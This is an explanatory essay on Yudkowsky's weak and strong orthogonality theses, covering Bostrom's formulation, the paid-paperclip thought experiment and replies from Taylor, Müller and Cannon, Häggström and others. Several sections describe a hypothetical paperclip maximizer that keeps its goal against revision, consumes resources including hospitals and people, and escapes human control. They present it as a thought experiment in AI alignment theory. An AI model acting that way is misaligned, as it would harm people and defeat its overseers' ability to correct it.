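# Yudkowsky's Weak and Strong Orthogonality Theses

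## What do the weak and strong orthogonality theses claim?

The orthogonality thesis, in its simplest form, is the claim that high intelligence does not commit an agent to any particular goal. A very capable artificial intelligence might care about human welfare, or about nothing except paperclips. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, introduced the term in 2012. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, distinguishes a weak version of the thesis, about which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, from a strong version, which adds a claim about how difficult such agents are to create.

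Yudkowsky set out both theses on Arbital, a website its founders planned as a successor to Wikipedia. By the time the project ended in 2017, he had written about a quarter of a million words there, mostly on AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that people would endorse. The team behind the discussion forum LessWrong moved Arbital's public pages there in February 2025, according to its announcement, *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*.

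### From Bostrom's thesis to Yudkowsky's two

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictured intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent. He wrote that, in principle, "more or less any level of intelligence" can go with "more or less any final goal". He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals, so an agent with foolish or wicked goals could still be highly intelligent. The phrase "more or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

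Yudkowsky's usual example is the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical agent whose only terminal goal, the thing it wants for its own sake, is to have as many paperclips as possible exist. It may also want steel, money or scientific knowledge, but only as instrumental goals, because they lead to paperclips. An agent in this sense is anything that chooses actions for their results, and it need not have a robot body. Its utility function, U, is a rule that scores outcomes, in this case by the number of paperclips. A policy, π, is a plan for what to do in each situation the agent may meet.

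E[U | π] is the score that the agent can expect if it follows policy π. The maximizer has to work out E[U | π₀] for a policy π₀ that it is considering, and find a policy for which the expected score is high. A goal is tractable if a feasible amount of computation is enough to find policies that achieve it. Making paperclips is tractable, since manufacturers already do it.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky infers the weak thesis from this: "somewhere in the design space is an agent that optimizes that goal". The design space is the set of all possible mind designs, including those that nobody will ever build. Paperclips are only an example, and the thesis is that for any tractable goal there can be agents, as intelligent as you like, that pursue it.

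The strong thesis is that such an agent need not be "twisted or complicated or inefficient", because "the agent is as tractable as the goal". Any difficulty in being a paperclip maximizer comes from working out which policies produce paperclips, not from wanting paperclips for their own sake. A person paid to produce them would face the same difficulty.

The weak thesis could be true even if the strong thesis is false. Suppose that any sufficiently clever mind that examined its own goals would notice that paperclips are pointless and give them up. A paperclip maximizer could still exist if it were designed with a blind spot, which Yudkowsky calls a defect of reflectivity, that kept it from noticing. But the blind spot would probably damage the rest of its thinking. A mind that was paid to make paperclips could admit that they were pointless, keep making them, and plan better than the maximizer.

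The weak thesis is about *arbitrarily* intelligent agents. If the blind spot limited the agent's intelligence no matter how much hardware it had, the weak thesis would fail along with the strong one, leaving only the claim that some paperclip maximizer exists. The strong thesis fails while the weak one holds if the defect only makes the agent less efficient. The damaged maximizer might need ten times the computing power to reach any given level of intelligence, but it could get there with enough hardware. Yudkowsky has suggested that an agent 95% as efficient as the best would be good enough for his purposes, so a small loss of efficiency would not worry him.

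Yudkowsky also defines the strong thesis so that it could turn out false. When he measures the difficulty of a goal, he counts only the search for outward actions that achieve outward results. If he counted every difficulty that a paperclip maximizer runs into, no extra difficulty could remain, and the thesis would be true by definition. An agent that can rewrite itself also faces questions such as how to make sure that it keeps pursuing U, or what kind of successor would pursue U. He accepts that orthogonality would be in trouble if those questions turned out to be especially hard for every goal except being nice to all sapient life.

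(The same two adjectives have another use: Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, call orthogonality strong if intelligence levels and goals are compatible in any environment, and weak if they are compatible in at least some.)

### Which goals and which designs count

"Any kind of goal" has exceptions. The first is a goal too hard for anyone to achieve. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that wants the SHA512 value of a digital description of the whole universe to be zero as often as possible. SHA512 is a standard function that scrambles any piece of data into a string of 512 bits with no usable pattern. Nobody knows how to achieve this goal with any amount of resources, so an agent's failure to achieve it would not be evidence about orthogonality. Yudkowsky also excludes contradictory goals, such as making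 the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

Goals that prescribe how the agent must think are a subtler exception. The goal "Make paperclips for some terminal reason other than valuing paperclips" constrains the agent's reasoning as well as the number of paperclips, and it could obviously conflict with some ways of reasoning. Stuart Armstrong, who defended a version of the thesis in *General purpose intelligence*, conceded that it is false if taken literally, and he ruled out goals such as "I want to be an idiot!" for a similar reason.

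In the comments on Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reader named Geraschenko posed a dilemma about exceptions like these. If the thesis permits every goal that our present understanding of intelligence does not rule out, it is probably false, since later theorems may rule out more. If it permits whatever goals powerful agents can in fact have, it is a tautology. The tractability test avoids the tautology because tractability depends on how hard a goal is to achieve, which one can judge without first knowing whether any agent could want it. The first objection is harder to dismiss. A future theorem might show that powerful minds cannot hold some tractable goal, and then even the weak thesis would be false as stated.

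An AI design that can pursue only some goals does much less to undermine the theses. AIXI-tl, a mathematically specified agent, is a version of the idealised design AIXI with limits on computing time and program length. It can pursue only goals that are direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. Nobody could easily adapt it to pursue the existence of enormous diamonds rather than the sensory input they would produce. Yudkowsky raises this limitation himself, but he claims that at least one suitable design exists for each tractable goal, which any number of unsuitable designs would not refute. To refute the weak thesis, one would need a tractable goal that no sufficiently intelligent design can pursue. To refute the strong thesis, it would be enough to find a tractable goal that every design has extra difficulty pursuing.

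### From "creating" to "existence"

The best-known sentence about the strong thesis used to read that there is no extra difficulty or complication "in creating an intelligent agent to pursue a goal". It now reads that there is none "in the existence of an intelligent agent that pursues a goal". The revision history of Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* has an entry under his name for 19 November 2023, with 28 characters added and 17 removed. This change of wording requires exactly those numbers, so he probably made it in that edit, though a character count can't prove it.

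The change matters because the old wording covered how hard an agent is to create, which depends on engineering. If the available training methods instil some goals easily and others only with great difficulty, the old sentence was false, however neatly the finished agents might work. Bostrom remarked in 2012 that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. That looks like an objection to the strong thesis under the old wording, but it is irrelevant under the new one, which concerns only the finished agent and how well it thinks.

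The edit looks more like a correction than a change of position. Yudkowsky had already written that the thesis need not be true of "every way of constructing agents", and in an earlier revision he had replaced talk of "specifying" an agent with talk of its "necessary internal cognition". He and Nate Soares say more explicitly in *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the thesis implies nothing about how easy or hard it is to create an AI with one objective or another. After the edit, readers can no longer use the strong thesis to judge whether a safe AI would be harder to build than a dangerous one.

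### What Yudkowsky opposes, and what he denies claiming

Yudkowsky is arguing against inevitabilism, the view that all sufficiently capable minds end up with some particular goal, whatever their design. He gives a gloomy example, in which every AI comes to care only about its own survival, and a comforting one, in which an AI built to make paperclips reflects on that goal, rejects it as stupid and comes to value all sapient life. A single possible design for a stable paperclip maximizer would refute both.

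Yudkowsky does not claim that anyone would want to build a paperclip maximizer. Orthogonality is a claim about which machines are possible, not a theory of ethics, so the possibility of a paperclip maximizer does not imply that paperclips are valuable. He also denies that orthogonality implies moral relativism, by which he means the view that all moralities equally lack objective justification.

Yudkowsky cares about the thesis because he regards it as a key premise for two practical propositions. The first is that people can build a nice AI, at least if "nice" means something definite enough that a person could do it if paid a billion dollars. The second is that they can also fail, and that the resulting AI will not decide to be nice on its own. The thesis supports both because, if minds can have any goal, they can have good goals or bad ones.

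### From possible to probable

Sasha Cooper's *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (2022) accuses people worried about AI of arguing that something is possible and then treating it as probable. They argue that almost any motivation could accompany high intelligence, but, according to Cooper, let their audience come away believing one of two stronger claims. The first is that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI. The second, more ambitious claim is that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated, so getting a friendly AI would take a lot of luck, given the enormous range of possible motivations.

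Cooper partly blames the word "orthogonal", which many people take to mean "uncorrelated", and tried to measure the confusion with polls. In one, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In another, with different wording, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility, though an early comment may have steered them. The samples are tiny and their results conflict, so nobody knows how common the misreading is. Cooper's own estimate is wide, at between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who know the thesis.

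The logical complaint is correct regardless of the polls. As a commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial* observed, the defensible version of the thesis is compatible with any probability of bad goals from 0 to 1. But the complaint is about an inference that neither Yudkowsky's nor Bostrom's statement of the thesis contains. Bostrom warned in a footnote that a combination can be logically possible without being easy to produce in practice. Possibility is also enough to refute inevitabilism, because a single exception disproves a claim about every possible mind.

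Orthogonality is only one premise in Yudkowsky's wider case for alarm. *AGI Ruin*, which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also lists the technical difficulty of alignment and instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same useful things, such as resources. One sentence there is looser, concluding from orthogonality and instrumental convergence alone that artificial general intelligence "by default does things we regard as harmful". "By default" implies something about which goals developers will actually get, which neither premise settles. A reader who took Yudkowsky to be making Cooper's stronger claims could fairly cite this sentence.

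A second, less obvious gap is that both of Yudkowsky's practical propositions are about *building* an AI, while the two theses are about which designs exist. A nice design might exist that no human method can reach. Yudkowsky saw this problem, and the Arbital copy contains three narrower statements, which he calls refinements, about what people can feasibly develop. They are in a block marked as a comment, and the current copy omits them. This is unfortunate, because the practical conclusions depend mostly on them.

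Implementation dependence is the claim that the methods available to human developers are varied enough to produce both AIs with the right values and AIs without them. Yudkowsky calls it the core of the argument that solving the alignment problem is both necessary and possible. Value loadability is the more demanding claim that at least one feasible method lets its users choose the finished agent's goal. Implementation dependence could be true without value loadability if one method always produced good values and another always produced bad ones.

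Pragmatic inevitability, the practical form of the opposing view, is the claim that almost all feasible methods lead to agents that behave as if they were pursuing one particular goal, G, perhaps among others. Even the strong thesis cannot refute this. If every training method that works produced agents bent on their own survival, an efficient paperclip maximizer would still be a possible design, but nobody could build it. Yudkowsky goes slightly too far in holding that implementation dependence refutes forecasts based on pragmatic inevitability. "Almost all" allows exceptions, so a rare method could produce an AI with good values while nearly all the others led to G.

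None of these refinements gives odds either, since estimating those requires studying the methods developers use. Yudkowsky and Soares attempt this in the fourth chapter of their book, where they argue that gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, most readily instils preferences that are complex, weird and unintended. In *Orthogonality*, they add that this argument is unrelated to the orthogonality thesis.

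## What does the offer to pay for paperclips show?

Few people can imagine wanting paperclips for their own sake, so Yudkowsky gives his readers an ordinary reason to want them. Suppose an alien came to Earth and credibly offered a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip people made. People would have no special intellectual difficulty in making a lot of them. They would need to answer the same two questions as a paperclip maximizer: how many paperclips would result from a policy π₀, and how can they find a policy π that would result in many?

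On Arbital, Yudkowsky raises the offer to a galaxy's worth of resources per paperclip, which would make paperclips everyone's top priority. People would still harvest food, because they could see that it helped them make more paperclips. An agent with a single overriding aim will still do other things if it can judge which of them serve that aim.

Armstrong made a similar argument in *General purpose intelligence*. He wrote that anyone who denies orthogonality must believe there is some goal G that a rich and highly motivated society could not achieve. He thought this contradicted everything we know about human nature. In a footnote, he imagined a truthful, powerful being that promises people great rewards if they design an efficient algorithm with goal G, and destruction if they fail. Unlike Yudkowsky's alien, which pays only for paperclips, this being rewards people for making an agent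 that has the goal.

### From being paid to wanting

Yudkowsky wants to reach a conclusion about an agent that nobody pays. One can reconstruct his argument as three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that aliens pay to make paperclips can plan well for making them.
2. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake faces the same planning problem.
3. Wanting paperclips for their own sake adds no further cost.
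4. So an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as the paid agent.

The strong thesis depends on premise 3, the claim that wanting adds no cost. The weak thesis could survive some extra cost.

The first premise is hard to deny. Yudkowsky extends it from ordinary people to "a superintelligent version of you", but a critic who rejects that step has to explain why greater intelligence would make anyone worse at earning money. The second premise is close enough to true, though the paid agent also has to judge whether the alien will keep its word, and it can spend its earnings on more wire. The comparison is fair only if both agents have the same resources and are compared on how well they think.

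### Achieving a goal and holding it

Anton Geraschenko, who raised the dilemma about exceptions, identified the weak point in Yudkowsky's argument in a comment thread on Arbital, *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal...* (2016). The argument looked to him like a claim about how hard different goals are to accomplish, which doesn't show how hard they are to hold.

The alien's workers never hold the paperclip goal. They want money, and their ordinary human goals still guide their planning. Suppose that the alien paid people to keep accounts in which 2 + 2 = 5. A competent bookkeeper could do it by working out the correct sums and then altering them. That would not show that someone who really believed that 2 + 2 = 5 could keep accounts equally well. In general, people's success at pretending to hold a belief or goal for money does not show that actually holding it would be harmless.

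The natural reply is that goals differ from beliefs about arithmetic, because a false belief makes an agent's predictions worse, while a goal only selects among the outcomes the agent predicts. An agent can work out how many paperclips a factory will produce without deciding whether paperclips are worth having. This is plausible, but it is a further claim about how a mind can be organised, and the alien's offer does not establish it.

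Some critics reject this separation. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. It therefore dismisses paperclip scenarios as highly unrealistic. The thought experiment partly answers this objection. Human brains evolved to keep people alive, yet people would still plan well for paperclips if they were paid enough, so a mind's planning is not confined to the goals that shaped it. But the workers would still care about food, safety and company, and perhaps they could not think well otherwise. Even so, evidence about evolved organisms can't show that every possible design has the same limitation.

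Yudkowsky accepts that special difficulties in continuing to pursue U, or in building successors that pursue U, would count against the thesis. The alien's workers hardly face either difficulty. Nobody has to make sure they keep wanting wealth, and they can recruit successors by telling them about the offer, which would motivate almost anyone. A paperclip maximizer has to build successors that share its unusual goal. It also has to decide for itself what a paperclip is, whereas the workers could ask the alien what it would pay for. Geraschenko wondered whether the maximizer might stretch the definition after learning that static electricity can hold papers together.

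Armstrong's version of the offer does address whether an agent can hold the goal, since his being rewards people for designing an agent that has it. But Yudkowsky's version is convincing because it draws on familiar experience, as people have made billions of paperclips. Armstrong's version lacks that support because people have never made a superintelligence with a goal of their choosing. Yudkowsky has to rely on other arguments, including one about reflective stability, to support the claim that holding the goal adds little difficulty.

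### The paperclip maximizer and the resource hoarder

One objection does concern agents with different goals. Some critics say that an agent that wants resources for their own sake will always be better at acquiring them than one that wants them only for paperclips, so the competent agents we meet will all want resources for their own sake. Yudkowsky replies in Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, mostly by working through a plan in detail.

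The paperclip maximizer's terminal goal, U₀, is the number of paperclips in the universe. Its first subgoal, W₁, is to get matter under its control. To do that, it must explore the universe and find matter (W₂), which requires building interstellar probes (W₃). At W₁₀, it is gathering one probe's materials in one place. At W₂₀, it is laying the next 20 sets of rails for a cart full of titanium, and at W₂₅, it is moving a controller upward.

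The agent must achieve each subgoal without undermining any goal higher in the chain. Let W₁′ be the set of all outcomes in which the agent controls matter, including matter that is useless for paperclips. The maximizer aims only for W₁, the subset of W₁′ for which the expected number of paperclips, E[U₀ | W₁], is high.

A hoarder whose terminal goal, U₁, is to acquire and keep resources needs the same probes, titanium and rails, and it too must avoid laying rails in a way that ruins the probe. Its chain of goals is one step shorter because it wants the resources for their own sake. Most of the intellectual work in both plans goes into finding out how to build factories and probes, and neither agent has to think about its terminal goal each time it lays a rail. Each has to do so only when an option could have distant consequences. One such option is to build an independent superintelligence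 that wants only railway track, which would lay the rails and then wreck everything else.

Yudkowsky draws a comparison with chess programs. A designer could build one out of competing parts, one of which tries to protect the queen whatever happens while another tries to control the centre. Historically, this has not been the most efficient way to play. Strong programs look for the move that gives the best chance of winning, even if it loses the queen. The example shows that unconditional urges make for bad chess, but not that they fail to achieve their own aims, since a program built to protect its queen might well keep it longer. Likewise, a hoarder would end up with more resources than a paperclip maximizer, if only because it never uses any up. This gives no reason to think that the hoarder is cleverer at finding titanium, because the difference lies in what the two agents do with it.

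Yudkowsky then supposes that a more demanding goal does make an agent less efficient. An agent that wants a future of worthwhile, enjoyable lives might have to check, at every level, that none of the computations it runs are themselves sentient. If this takes 5% more computing, he argues, the agent should still do it, because the alternative is to build subagents that need less computing but never give back the resources they hoard, and those would be worse than useless to it.

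The 5% overhead is compatible with the strong thesis, which allows for difficulty in achieving a goal but no added difficulty from holding it. An agent that aliens paid to bring about the same future would have to make the same checks, so the overhead belongs to the difficulty of achieving the goal and is no evidence that holding it adds difficulty. Whether an agent with such an overhead could survive competition from hoarders is a separate question.

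### Science without curiosity

A similar objection is that a paperclip maximizer would be a poor scientist. With no curiosity of its own, it would study paperclips and ignore electromagnetism, and more inquisitive agents would overtake it. Yudkowsky answers that the critic is claiming to know a better way of producing paperclips than the agent does. If the critic can see that studying physics will lead to more paperclips, an agent that understands at least as much can see it too, and it will study physics for as long as doing so helps it make more paperclips. This argument from instrumental convergence implies that at least some designs need no terminal goal of doing science.

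A small-scale experiment offers some support. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a small language model to choose among three slot machines with unknown odds. They rewarded it only for winning, with no bonus for trying new things. The odds stayed fixed for about 30 rounds at a time, so what the model learned early could help it win later. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, the model scored 0.70. Two standard methods with exploration built in scored 0.61 and 0.50. When the odds changed after about one round, or the model could remember very little, it did roughly as well as random choice.

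The result fits Yudkowsky's argument, though less neatly than the scores suggest. Rentschler and Roberts trained the model on records of random play, so it did not have to gather its own data during training. In the slot-machine task, it kept exploring even when training gave it no credit for later rounds. That part of its exploration can't have been a means to future winnings, and Rentschler and Roberts attribute it to a side effect of how the model handles uncertainty.

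Built-in curiosity can even hinder learning. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses a novelty reward that is larger for observations the agent has seen less often. In its example, the agent can inspect its surroundings or keep a randomly changing display switched on. Over a long enough period, leaving the display on yields more reward because it keeps producing varied observations, even though the agent already knows they are random and learns nothing about the world from them. An agent that valued information only for its uses would have no reason to keep watching.

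### An odd belief in place of an odd value

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, largely accepts the thought experiment but thinks it supports Yudkowsky's opponents. In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), she points out that Yudkowsky has his readers keep their human values and adopt an odd belief, that paperclips bring riches. (She would rather place the payment in the far future, perhaps in another universe, where believing in it would be more like having a terminal goal.) If a belief can replace a value in this way, the two are to some extent interchangeable, and more than one combination of beliefs and values fits the same behaviour.

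Suppose an agent can either build a paperclip factory or plant wheat, and it assigns a probability of 1/2 to the aliens paying. A second agent assigns a probability of 2/3 to the aliens paying, but its utilities if they pay are half as large as the first agent's.

| Agent and action | Utility if the aliens pay | Utility if they don't | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent (1/2, 1/2): factory | 12 | 0 | 6 |
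| First agent: wheat | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Second agent (2/3, 1/3): factory | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Second agent: wheat | 2 | 6 | 3⅓ |

The second agent trusts the aliens more than the first does and cares less about what happens if they pay. Both agents build the factory, and they would agree about any other choice. If the first agent assigns an action utility u₁ if the aliens pay and u₂ if they don't, the action's expected utility is ½(u₁ + u₂) for the first agent. For the second agent, it is ⅔ × ½u₁ + ⅓ × u₂, or ⅓(u₁ + u₂). This is always two thirds of the first agent's expected utility, so both agents rank actions the same way.

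Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows that if an agent maximises expected utility and gives every state of the world a non-zero probability, its choices also fit any other set of non-zero probabilities, provided we adjust the utilities to match. He also argues that the problem is less general than his colleagues assume. Some other models of choice are less exposed to it, and under certain assumptions choices can reveal an agent's beliefs even when the agent cannot influence which state occurs.

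Taylor uses the duality to argue against the strong thesis. A more intelligent agent revises its beliefs, so beliefs do not vary freely with intelligence, and if values are interchangeable with beliefs, then values probably don't either. But only part of a belief is interchangeable in this way. Suppose both agents receive a message that is three times as likely if the aliens are going to pay. The first agent's probability rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the second's from 2/3 to 6/7. The factory now beats wheat by 9 to 4.5 for the first agent and by about 5.1 to 2.6 for the second. Neither agent has changed its utilities, and they still agree on every choice. Only a starting weight moved between value and belief, and evidence does not change that weight. So the example gives no reason to expect that learning will change an agent's goals.

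Taylor anticipates a reply of this kind. She doubts that the beliefs of real agents divide so cleanly into a part that changes on reflection and a part that doesn't, and she ranks the duality argument below another of her arguments for the obliqueness thesis. Her doubt may be justified for agents with limited computing power, but the duality doesn't support it. The duality shows that an observer can't always tell from an agent's choices what it believes and what it wants. A designer who has written a paperclip-counting function into an agent doesn't have to guess. And if we rescale that function differently in different worlds, it no longer simply counts paperclips.

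### Equal competence, different conduct

Belief in the alien's offer is a poor substitute for a terminal goal in at least one respect. The alien's workers would stop making paperclips if they found out that the offer was a fraud, whereas a paperclip maximizer would continue.

John Wentworth and David Lorell describe a broader difference between instrumental and terminal goals in *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing than Terminal Goals* (2025). They imagine someone whose only terminal goal is to bake a chocolate cake. The baker doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. If the baker has run out of cocoa powder, getting some is an instrumental goal. A melted oven or a carton of broken eggs would then be a disaster, because the cake still needs them. An instrumental goal therefore comes with unstated conditions about not making the agent's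 other subgoals much harder. The conditions go further in a restaurant, where the terminal goal is the success of the business. A chef who bakes a cake for one customer must leave ingredients for tomorrow's unknown orders and put the eggs back where the other chefs will find them.

The alien's workers are like the chef. They want paperclips to gain wealth, and they want wealth so they can lead the lives they would like, so they would not melt down their hospitals for wire or turn their children into paperclips. A paperclip maximizer would keep hospitals and farms only as long as they led to more paperclips. The workers and the maximizer could be equally good at planning how to make paperclips and still treat everything else very differently.

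The strong thesis concerns how hard it is to be a capable paperclip maximizer, so this is no objection to it. If anything, it helps the thesis, because the unpaid agent has fewer conditions to satisfy. But a reader who pictures the maximizer as a well-paid factory owner will misjudge how it behaves, even though the picture is accurate about its competence.

Wentworth and Lorell hope to use the difference to build an AI with no terminal goals, which would try not to obstruct the subgoals that most agents share. This is still a research proposal. They acknowledge that an agent with an ordinary instrumental goal has reason to protect only the other means to the same end. The chef who looks after the restaurant's eggs, for example, might be willing to ruin a taxi driver in another city.

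## How much do Yudkowsky's other arguments prove?

The alien's offer leaves open whether a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could think as well as one that was paid to make them. Yudkowsky has other arguments that bear on this, which Arbital lists roughly in order of strength. He also checks, as a sceptic might suggest, whether the same reasoning would show that highly intelligent minds can believe 2 + 2 = 5, in which case it would prove too much.

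### The number of possible minds

All human beings have a cerebral cortex, a cerebellum and a thalamus, so they occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds. Yudkowsky asks his readers to imagine that a string of a million zeros and ones specifies each mind. This gives 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible minds, a number with about 300,000 digits. Any one of them could make the claim that some mind has a property P true, and the claim that no mind has P false.

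Yudkowsky admits that the argument fails the test, because P could just as well be the belief that 2 + 2 = 5. A reader who finds a desire for paperclips as bizarre as that belief may grant that such minds exist somewhere, but expect them to be weak or hampered by other defects. He writes that for such a reader, the argument supports at best an "ultraweak" version of orthogonality.

Geraschenko pressed the point in 2016 with the example of circular preferences. An agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples would pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with and less money. The number of possible minds gives us as much reason to believe in arbitrarily powerful agents like this one as in powerful paperclip maximizers. Geraschenko compared the argument to a claim that, with so many integers, some integer must have two different prime factorizations.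 The only way to write 12 as a product of primes is 2 × 2 × 3, and a single theorem rules out a second factorization for every integer. He thought a theorem might likewise show that great cognitive power restricts an agent's goals.

Yudkowsky conceded that his argument "doesn't finish the story", and that if it did, it would also prove that powerful agents can have circular preferences. He keeps it to correct people's habit of asking what AI will want as if AI were a single foreign tribe, and guessing that it will mostly want to be left alone. The argument is reasonable for that purpose, but it contains nothing about intelligence, so it doesn't establish even the weak thesis.

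### Facts and values

The philosopher David Hume noticed that writers on morality slide from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be. Someone can see through a window that the sun is shining, but to conclude that they ought to go outside, they also need a premise such as "it is better to be warm than cold." Yudkowsky interprets words like "ought" and "better" as referring to an ordering of outcomes. He needs only a modest version of Hume's point, that people can discover facts without consulting that ordering. He doesn't need to settle whether anyone can derive an "ought" from facts alone.

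The number of paperclips a policy would produce is a matter of fact, so Hume's distinction gives some support to the premise that wanting paperclips for their own sake adds no difficulty. The alien's offer gave no support for that premise.

Yudkowsky offers a shallow and a deep way to understand the maximizer in these terms. On the shallow reading, it ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips, while people rank them by how good they are. On the deep reading, it computes only facts about paperclips and has no opinion about what is good, so it is not disagreeing with anyone about the value of human life when it takes a person apart for their atoms.

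He prefers the deep reading because the shallow one leaves room to ask whether such an intelligent agent would see that goodness is better justified than paperclips. Replying that the maximizer also has its own standard of justification still makes it sound like a party to a moral argument. On the deep reading, it considers only how many paperclips would result from running a new decision algorithm, not whether the algorithm is justified. Its behaviour is therefore no evidence about which values are justified, which is why he denies that orthogonality implies moral relativism.

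Whether this argument passes the arithmetic test depends on how one states it. One could argue that every preference has a cause inside the mind, and that a different cause would produce a different preference. That version fails the test, because the same is true of the belief that 2 + 2 = 4. Yudkowsky's better version is that an ordering of outcomes is not a property of the material world, since there is no goodness among the quarks. A designer can therefore change how a mind ranks actions without changing how it predicts quarks, but changing its arithmetic would change those predictions.

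The argument still has a gap, because an agent with limited time must choose which experiments to run and which questions to think about, and that choice requires an ordering. Yudkowsky raises this problem, but his answer breaks off mid-sentence, while appealing to instrumental convergence. The Arbital page is an unfinished draft here. The next sentence also stops short, the heading "Arguments pro" has nothing under it, and the replies to three objections are only notes marked "Todo".

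Yudkowsky could add that the maximizer can choose its questions the same way it chooses whether to study physics, by how useful they are for making paperclips. But judging this takes effort, and we can't work out how much from Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought" statements. The distinction therefore supports the weak thesis and makes the strong thesis plausible, but it doesn't show that a mind with limited computing power can keep its facts and its goals separate without extra effort.

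### Must moral knowledge motivate every mind?

Some people hold that anyone who truly knows what is right must feel moved to do it. Yudkowsky calls this universalist moral internalism. He distinguishes it from the more usual form of internalism, on which a speaker who calls something right is claiming, among other things, to be motivated by it. The usual form concerns what moral words mean and is compatible with orthogonality. The universalist form is not, since a paperclip maximizer could know everything about morality and remain unmoved. Yudkowsky lists six ways out of the conflict:

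- Suspect a hidden flaw in the reasoning about the maximizer.
- Deny that it is intelligent, even if it is building Dyson spheres, vast structures that would capture a star's energy.
- Deny that it truly understands morality, even if it predicts very accurately what people will say about it.
- Reject orthogonality and predict that the maximizer will be less capable than an intact mind.
- Accept nihilism, on the grounds that a true moral argument would have to persuade everyone and none persuades the maximizer.
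- Give up universalist internalism.

Anyone who denies that the maximizer is intelligent, or that it understands morality, is only describing the same behavior in different words. Nihilists and former internalists both accept that the maximizer is possible. Only the hidden flaw and the loss of capability remain as real objections to orthogonality, and a critic who relies on either has to say what the flaw is or what the maximizer would do badly. Even then, a loss of efficiency alone would not refute the weak thesis.

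### Reflection as part of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, have a more careful objection. They accept that orthogonality is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to given goals, but reject its use in the argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. The argument's other premise is that AI will surpass people and escape their control, which they think requires general intelligence, like the human kind but greater. People can reflect on their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a poor aim in life and drop it, so a mind that surpassed people in nearly every domain should be able to do the same.

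Müller and Cannon argue that a defender of orthogonality has four options. The defender could say that an intelligent agent might be unable to reflect on its goals, might be able but unwilling to, might reflect on them but never revise them, or might revise them but not act on the result. They reply that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the four options in his reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He rules out the inability to reflect, because a superintelligence by definition has the abilities that people have. He also rules out a failure to act on revised goals, because an AI's goals are simply whatever it acts towards. He leaves open how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals. He defends the remaining option, that it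 would reflect on them but almost never revise them. An agent wondering whether to preserve ecosystems rather than make paperclips needs a criterion for comparing the two goals. While it is still wondering, its criterion is the number of paperclips, so it should usually keep its present goal.

Patrik Lindenfors, an evolutionary biologist, asked Häggström why the maximizer couldn't rise above this narrow view. Häggström answered that, if it did, its goal had never been simply to maximize paperclips, but to make them until something worthier came along. This answer is correct but proves little, because it makes it true by definition that a paperclip maximizer keeps its goal. A critic can still ask whether every highly intelligent agent must have goals that it would drop for worthier ones.

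Müller and Cannon's evidence doesn't show that either. The human example shows that some general intelligences revise their goals, but the weak thesis is false only if all sufficiently intelligent minds would give up some tractable goal. They also remark that people often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with another, but an agent with a single terminal goal would lack that reason to reflect. Häggström allows that his reasoning might fail if there are objective moral truths, which the agent could discover and which might not depend on its goals.

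### Gandhi's pill

Yudkowsky uses his own example to argue for reflective stability, the idea that an agent would keep its goal. Someone offers Gandhi, who doesn't want people to be murdered, a pill that will make him want to kill. Gandhi knows what the pill does and expects that he would murder people if he took it. He regards that outcome as bad, so he refuses. In the same way, a paperclip maximizer will not rewrite itself to promote the welfare of sapient life, because its future self would then make fewer paperclips.

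The arithmetic test produces a parody of this argument. A person who thinks the sky is green won't want to become someone who thinks it is blue, since they would consider that a mistake, so all beliefs are equally stable. The parody fails because a sensible agent knows that sensors carry information about the sky, and it will want to change its mind if a sensor shows blue. No sensor carries similar information about whether to want paperclips. If the maximizer made its goal depend on a sensor reading, it would expect fewer paperclips as a result.

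Mathematical versions of the argument make its conditions explicit. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences of doing so and judges the future by its current utility function. Gandhi meets both conditions, but an agent that misunderstood the label on the pill would fail the first and might swallow it.

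Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goal. In their view, it requires an agent to take suitable means to the ends it has, and an agent that drops a goal never breaks this requirement. Before dropping the goal, the agent hasn't yet failed to achieve it, and afterward it no longer has that end.

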